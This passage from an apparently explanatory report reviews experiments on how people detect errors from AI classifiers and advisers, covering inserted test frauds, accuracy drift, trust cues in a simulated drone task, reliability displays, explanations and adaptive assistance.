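Inserted cases can also test the classifier, if the organisation sends them through it. Suppose the bank adds 200 artificial frauds, copied from past cases, to its payments each month. At a detection rate of 80%, the classifier flags about 160. If a faulty update lowers detection of every kind of fraud to 50%, the classifier flags about 100, and the bank can see the decline within a month. An audit of unflagged payments needed a sample of about 5,000 to give a similarly dependable warning.

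But detection may instead fall because some criminals have switched to a new method that the classifier never flags:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds by known methods | 1,000 | 625 |
| Frauds by the new method | 0 | 375 |
| True flags | 800 | 500 |
| Share of all real frauds flagged | 80% | 50% |
| Share of artificial frauds flagged | 80% | 80% |

The classifier still flags 80% of the artificial frauds because they all use old methods. True flags fall to 500, as they would if fraud had become rarer. The test would therefore make the bank more confident in the wrong explanation, that fraud has become rarer. Reviewers who had practised on the same old cases would have learned to look for features that the new frauds lack.

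The bank could keep its test cases up to date by adding frauds found in random audits of unflagged payments. The test cases would still lag behind new fraud methods, because someone has to find the first examples of a method before the bank can copy them.

Another approach is to teach people what harmless cases look like, so that they can notice anything unfamiliar. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training* (2021) tested this in four experiments. Novices learned to recognise 14 categories of permitted items instead of particular threats, and could then search simulated baggage effectively. A fraud reviewer might similarly study ordinary payments, although a new kind of fraud that closely resembles them would still be hard to spot.

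## Road inspection by drone and other interface tests: displays that help people catch errors

Inserted test images and practice with failures prepare people before they meet a difficult case. A display can help while they are deciding, for example by showing how reliable the classifier is, explaining its answer or making them pause. Most tests of such displays used aids whose accuracy stayed constant. An exception is a road inspection experiment in which a simulated drone's accuracy dropped abruptly when the weather changed.

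### A drone in a thunderstorm

In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020), participants flew a simulated drone along a route and checked the road for potholes. At each checkpoint, they could leave the inspection to the drone's software or inspect a photograph themselves. The researchers told them that people were right 75% of the time on average, and that the software was very reliable, though its reliability could vary with the weather.

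The software was 90% reliable at the first six checkpoints. Then a thunderstorm began, the view darkened and reliability fell to 50%. An on-screen gauge showed the drop. Participants who chose the automatic inspection saw its result beside the photograph, but nobody found out the right answers. Participants who inspected by hand during the storm were right 86% of the time, so the best policy was to stop using the software once the storm began.

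In four of the five groups, participants received a cue if they seemed to trust the software too much. The cue appeared when a participant chose the automatic inspection during the storm and had already done so at one of the previous two checkpoints. Depending on the group, it was a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or a written warning that the choice might not be a good idea.

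| Cue | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, storm | Accuracy in the storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Warning triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Cartoon drone | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| Written warning | 17% | 63% | 72% |

All four groups with cues inspected more by hand, while the group with only the gauge did not clearly change its choices. The differences in accuracy could be due to chance (*p* = 0.18). The group with the written warning scored higher than the group without a cue (0.92 compared with 0.38) on *d*′, which measures how well people and software together told potholes from intact road.

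The written warning led people to inspect more checkpoints by hand, and that change is enough to explain its result. If people inspect 63% of checkpoints by hand with 86% accuracy and leave the rest to software that is right half the time, we would expect 73% accuracy, close to the observed 72%. There is no sign that the warning helped people recognise which of the software's results were wrong.

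The groups may also have differed in other ways. Of the 194 participants, Okamura and Yamada excluded the 78 who flew off course and ran out of time, which left groups of 18 to 29 people.

### When the system misjudges its own reliability

The program bases its decision to give a cue on whether the software or the person is the better inspector, and on which of them the person chooses. People presumably choose whichever they think is better, so choosing the software when it is actually worse indicates excessive trust, and working by hand when the software is actually better indicates insufficient trust. The experiment tested cues only for excessive trust.

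The inference can fail when people have other reasons for their choice. Automatic inspection took about 10 seconds and manual inspection about 15, so a participant in a hurry might have used software they didn't trust. Okamura and Yamada suggest adjusting the rule to account for such motives.

Drift creates a more serious problem. In the experiment, the program had the correct figure for the software's reliability because the researchers had set it. A system in use has to estimate that figure, for example from its sensors. A camera can register a storm, but it may register nothing when the relation between the features and the right answer changes. Suppose that the person is right 86% of the time, and that the program gives cues for both excessive and insufficient trust:

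| True reliability | System's estimate | If the person uses the system | If the person works by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | No cue | Cue to use the system |
| 50% | 50% | Cue to work by hand | No cue |
| 50% | 90% | No cue | Cue to use the system |

In the last row, people who miss the failure get no warning, and people who have noticed it and returned to manual work get a cue to use the failing system again. Following that cue would lower their accuracy from 86% to 50%.

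An audit can correct the estimate. The ideal observer from the phone-screen task would need about six cases on average to detect a drop in accuracy from 90% to 50%, but 67 to detect a drop to 80%. Either drop would make the person a more accurate inspector than the classifier.

### More acceptance or better discrimination

If a display makes people more suspicious, they will catch more errors even if they reject advice at random. To find out whether the display helps people tell correct advice from wrong, researchers need to measure both the percentage of correct advice that people accept and the percentage of wrong advice that they reject. Adding the two and subtracting 100 gives the gap between how often people accept correct advice and how often they accept wrong advice. The gap is zero for someone who accepts everything, rejects everything or tosses a coin.

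Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) reported both measures in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. Their 240 participants judged whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable, with advice from a language model that was right 75% of the time. The model based this advice on photographs and technical details together. Some participants also saw the model's answers based on the photographs alone and on the details alone, and some saw written explanations.

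| Display | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Gap | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined advice only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 11.6 points | 61.8% |
| With separate assessments | 72.1% | 36.4% | 8.5 points | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 71.9% | 40.0% | 11.9 points | 63.9% |
| With both | 77.4% | 35.4% | 12.8 points | 66.9% |

The fullest display raised accuracy by five percentage points but hardly changed the gap. Participants did better mainly because they accepted more advice from an aid that was usually right. If they had accepted all of its advice, their accuracy would have been higher still, at 75%.

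When the two assessments of a car agreed, showing them separately raised acceptance of correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0% but lowered rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When they disagreed, showing them separately changed almost nothing. Agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right, because Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the advice was correct for 75% of them whether or not the assessments agreed. Both assessments also came from the same model, so they could share the same mistake. Participants received no outcome feedback, so they could not learn whether agreement or disagreement predicted accuracy.

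Extra acceptance is useful only while the aid is good. Averaged over the versions with and without explanations, the separate assessments raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.8% to 74.7% and lowered rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. If people kept those habits while the aid's accuracy changed, their final accuracy would be:

| Aid's accuracy | Without separate assessments | With separate assessments |
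|---|---|---|
| 75% | 62.8% | 65.0% |
| 55% | 57.2% | 57.2% |
| 40% | 53.1% | 51.4% |

A developer who tested the display only when the aid was 75% accurate would adopt it, but the display would do harm if the aid's accuracy later fell below 55%.

### Telling people how reliable an aid is

A reliability display is meant to make people accept more advice from a good aid and less from a bad one. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, using transcripts of an old television game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person. Participants guessed who was telling the truth in five transcripts, then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. The AI was right on one, two or three of the five, depending on the group. Half of the groups learned this figure before deciding whether to switch.

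| AI's accuracy | Switched to AI's guess, accuracy not stated | Switched, accuracy stated | Change in participants' accuracy, not stated | Change, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | +10 points | +10 points |

Without the figure, participants relied on all three AIs about equally, and the worst one lowered their accuracy. With the figure, they switched to the two weaker AIs less often and avoided that loss. Only the changes of five and ten points were statistically clear.

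The AIs' quality differed between groups and did not change over time, but the results suggest what an outdated display might do. Participants who did not know the AI's accuracy expected it to be about 60% on average. For those whose AI was right only 20% of the time, this expectation was as wrong as a display that still showed 60% after a classifier's accuracy had fallen to 20%.

A single accuracy figure cannot help people tell the AI's right guesses from its wrong ones, because it is the same for both. People who switch to the AI's guess less often avoid some of its errors but also miss some of its correct guesses. The switch rates in the table include switches to both right and wrong guesses.

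It is less clear why an accuracy figure changed decisions in the game-show task but the drone's gauge did not. Participants in the game-show task read the figure in a sentence just before deciding and had nothing else to watch. The drone's gauge was in a corner of the screen while people flew through a storm. Okamura and Yamada also suggest their participants might have needed more time to connect the gauge with the software's performance.

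*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (Tatasciore and Loft, 2025) compared two other kinds of display. "Transparency" shows people more about how an automated system arrives at its advice, while trust-calibration feedback aims to match their trust to the system's capabilities. According to Liu, greater transparency made people's use of the automation more accurate, and the feedback added little. As the car experiment illustrates, overall accuracy can improve just because people accept more advice, so this finding also needs the two separate measures.

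### Explanations and the cost of checking

In the car experiment, explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Rejection of wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a drop that could be due to chance. These results are better than those from the separate assessments, but the explanations did not clearly help people tell right advice from wrong.

Explanations can even distract people from errors. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which people who could see how a model reached its predictions were less likely to notice large mistakes. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to people focusing on the model's reasoning instead of the case. They also cite Fok and Weld (2024), who argue that an explanation is most useful when it lets people verify the answer.

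*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) cites a Stanford analysis which found that explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when using the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to scrutinise the output.

Suppose a reviewer at the bank needs five minutes to check a flagged payment from scratch. The explanation "unusual spending" saves no time, because the reviewer still has to read the account's history. If the explanation is instead that the card was used in two distant cities within 20 minutes, the reviewer can check it by comparing two entries, perhaps in 20 seconds. For 100 flags, that would cut the work from more than eight hours to about 35 minutes.

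But this kind of explanation helps only when the error is in something people can check. The bank's classifier gives no explanation for a payment it did not flag. An AI scribe could expose invented facts by quoting the part of the conversation that supports each statement in a clinical note, but it could not quote an instruction it had overlooked.

People also need a reason to make the check. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes an experiment with 450 participants, half of whom could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected faulty advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. Because the same people received both the bonus and the feedback, we can't tell which mattered. The figures also cover only wrong advice, so greater suspicion of all advice could also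 explain the increase.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Some designs deliberately slow people down. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) on "cognitive forcing functions", obstacles such as a checklist or a timer meant to make people think before they accept a suggestion. The 200 participants, recruited online, made better decisions with these obstacles than with explanations when a simulated AI was set up to be wrong, but they disliked the obstacles.

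Asking people for their own answer before they see the advice is another such obstacle. It gives them something to compare the advice with, but it does not reliably protect them from a failing aid. The chess players chose a move before seeing the AI's suggestion, and their share of good final moves still dropped to 21% when the AI got worse.

Letting people decide when to ask for advice may also help. Liu cites a 2025 study by Nair and colleagues in which people were less swayed by misleading advice when they had asked for it than when they got it without asking.

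A reviewer of flagged cases cannot easily decide before seeing the classifier's advice, because the flag is the advice. The bank could mix its 2,780 flagged payments with an equal number of random unflagged ones and hide which were which until the reviewer had judged each payment. This would double the number of payments to review, but it would also audit the unflagged payments for missed fraud. The reviewer could expect to find about six missed frauds among them initially and about 14 after detection fell to 50%.

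### Assistance that adapts to trust

If constant obstacles tire people, a system could use them only when people are most likely to misjudge its advice. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this in *Adjust for Trust* with laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. For each of 30 problems, participants answered, saw an AI's advice and stated confidence, gave a final answer and learned the correct one. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

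Doctors' trust in the AI predicted both kinds of mistake. When they and the AI had initially disagreed, doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. In the same type of case, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason then changed the display according to the last rating. Below 5, the AI gave reasons for its advice. Above 8, it gave reasons why the advice might be wrong. In one experiment, a language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, advised 60 people on science questions, and half of them received these adaptive explanations:

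| Measure, when participant and AI disagreed | No explanations | Adaptive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice rejected, at low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted, at high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Gap between acceptance of correct and of wrong advice, at low or high trust | 16.5 points | 31.8 points |
| Final accuracy, at low or high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Unlike the displays in the car experiment, this one nearly doubled the gap, which suggests better discrimination and not only a shift in acceptance. However, the comparison is not fully random, because explanations can change people's later trust ratings, and those ratings determined which answers entered the table.

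The effect of explanations and pauses depended on when people saw them. In experiments with a simulated AI, explanations helped less when they appeared on every problem, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors' decisions worse. People accepted wrong advice less often when they were forced to pause for 10 seconds while their trust was high. Showing a message that the AI was "thinking" for 10 seconds while their trust was low did not help.

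This design does not need an estimate of the AI's reliability, so drift cannot cause the kind of error it could cause in the drone's program. But the design treats high trust as a problem even when that trust is justified. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a person has good reason to rate it 9, and a list of possible objections may lead them to reject correct advice. If the AI's accuracy then falls to 55% and the person's rating drops to 7, the design stops showing objections when the person needs them.

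The system also has to estimate how much people trust it, because few reviewers would rate their trust after every case. Srinivasan and Thomason tested five ways of estimating trust from the history of answers and outcomes. The best method's estimates had a correlation of 0.51 with people's ratings. When used to identify moments of low or high trust, no method scored above 0.5 out of 1 on a measure that combines detection rate and precision.

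### Direct answers and later errors

The format of assistance can also affect how well people detect a later failure. *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024) compared a chatbot that gave only instructions, one that gave only answers, and one that gave both. Spatola (2026) reports that formats built for immediate efficiency, especially direct answers, were associated with growing reliance. When the system later gave incorrect guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors.

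This matters for classifiers because a label such as "fraud" is a direct answer. People who receive direct answers may get out of the habit of checking them. Another possible explanation is that they have no way to check, whereas people with instructions can follow them and discover that an answer doesn't fit. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving everyone the instructions when the errors begin. If people who were used to direct answers still overlooked the errors, habit would be the more likely cause.

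### Costs, and tests with changing reliability

Only the drone experiment changed an aid's reliability by a known amount during the task. Spatola's experiment tested errors that came after a period of use, and neither experiment tested gradual drift.

| Design | Aid's errors during the test | Cost in time | Effect on correct advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written warning, Okamura and Yamada | Rose abruptly from 10% to 50% | About 5 seconds more per manual inspection | People gave up software results that were right half the time |
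| Stated accuracy, Bhattacharya and colleagues | Different constant rates between groups | One sentence to read | Fewer switches to weaker AIs, including when they were right |
| Separate assessments, Mishra and colleagues | Constant 25% | Two more assessments to read | Rejection fell from 30% to 25% |
| Explanations, Mishra and colleagues | Constant 25% | Up to three explanations to read | Rejection fell from 30% to 25% |
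| Forcing functions, Buçinca and colleagues | Some deliberately wrong suggestions | A delay or an extra step, which people disliked | The reported benefit concerns wrong suggestions |
| Adaptive explanations, Srinivasan and Thomason | No planned change | At least 15 seconds per supporting explanation in the simulated-AI tests | At low trust, rejection fell from 65% to 44% |
| Direct answers, Spatola | Incorrect guidance after a period of use | Intended to save time | The reported harm concerns incorrect guidance |

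A 10-second pause on each of the bank's 2,780 flags would add almost eight hours to reviewers' work. Pausing on only a third of them would add about two and a half hours, but the bank would need a good way to choose that third.

Liu recommends comparing interfaces under the same planned failure and reporting both how well people perform when the advice is wrong and how much they benefit when it is correct. To study drifting errors, such a test would also need the classifier to decline slowly, followed by a period after its repair to see whether people start accepting good advice again. It should include cases the classifier does not flag, because a cue or explanation attached to a flag cannot draw attention to them.
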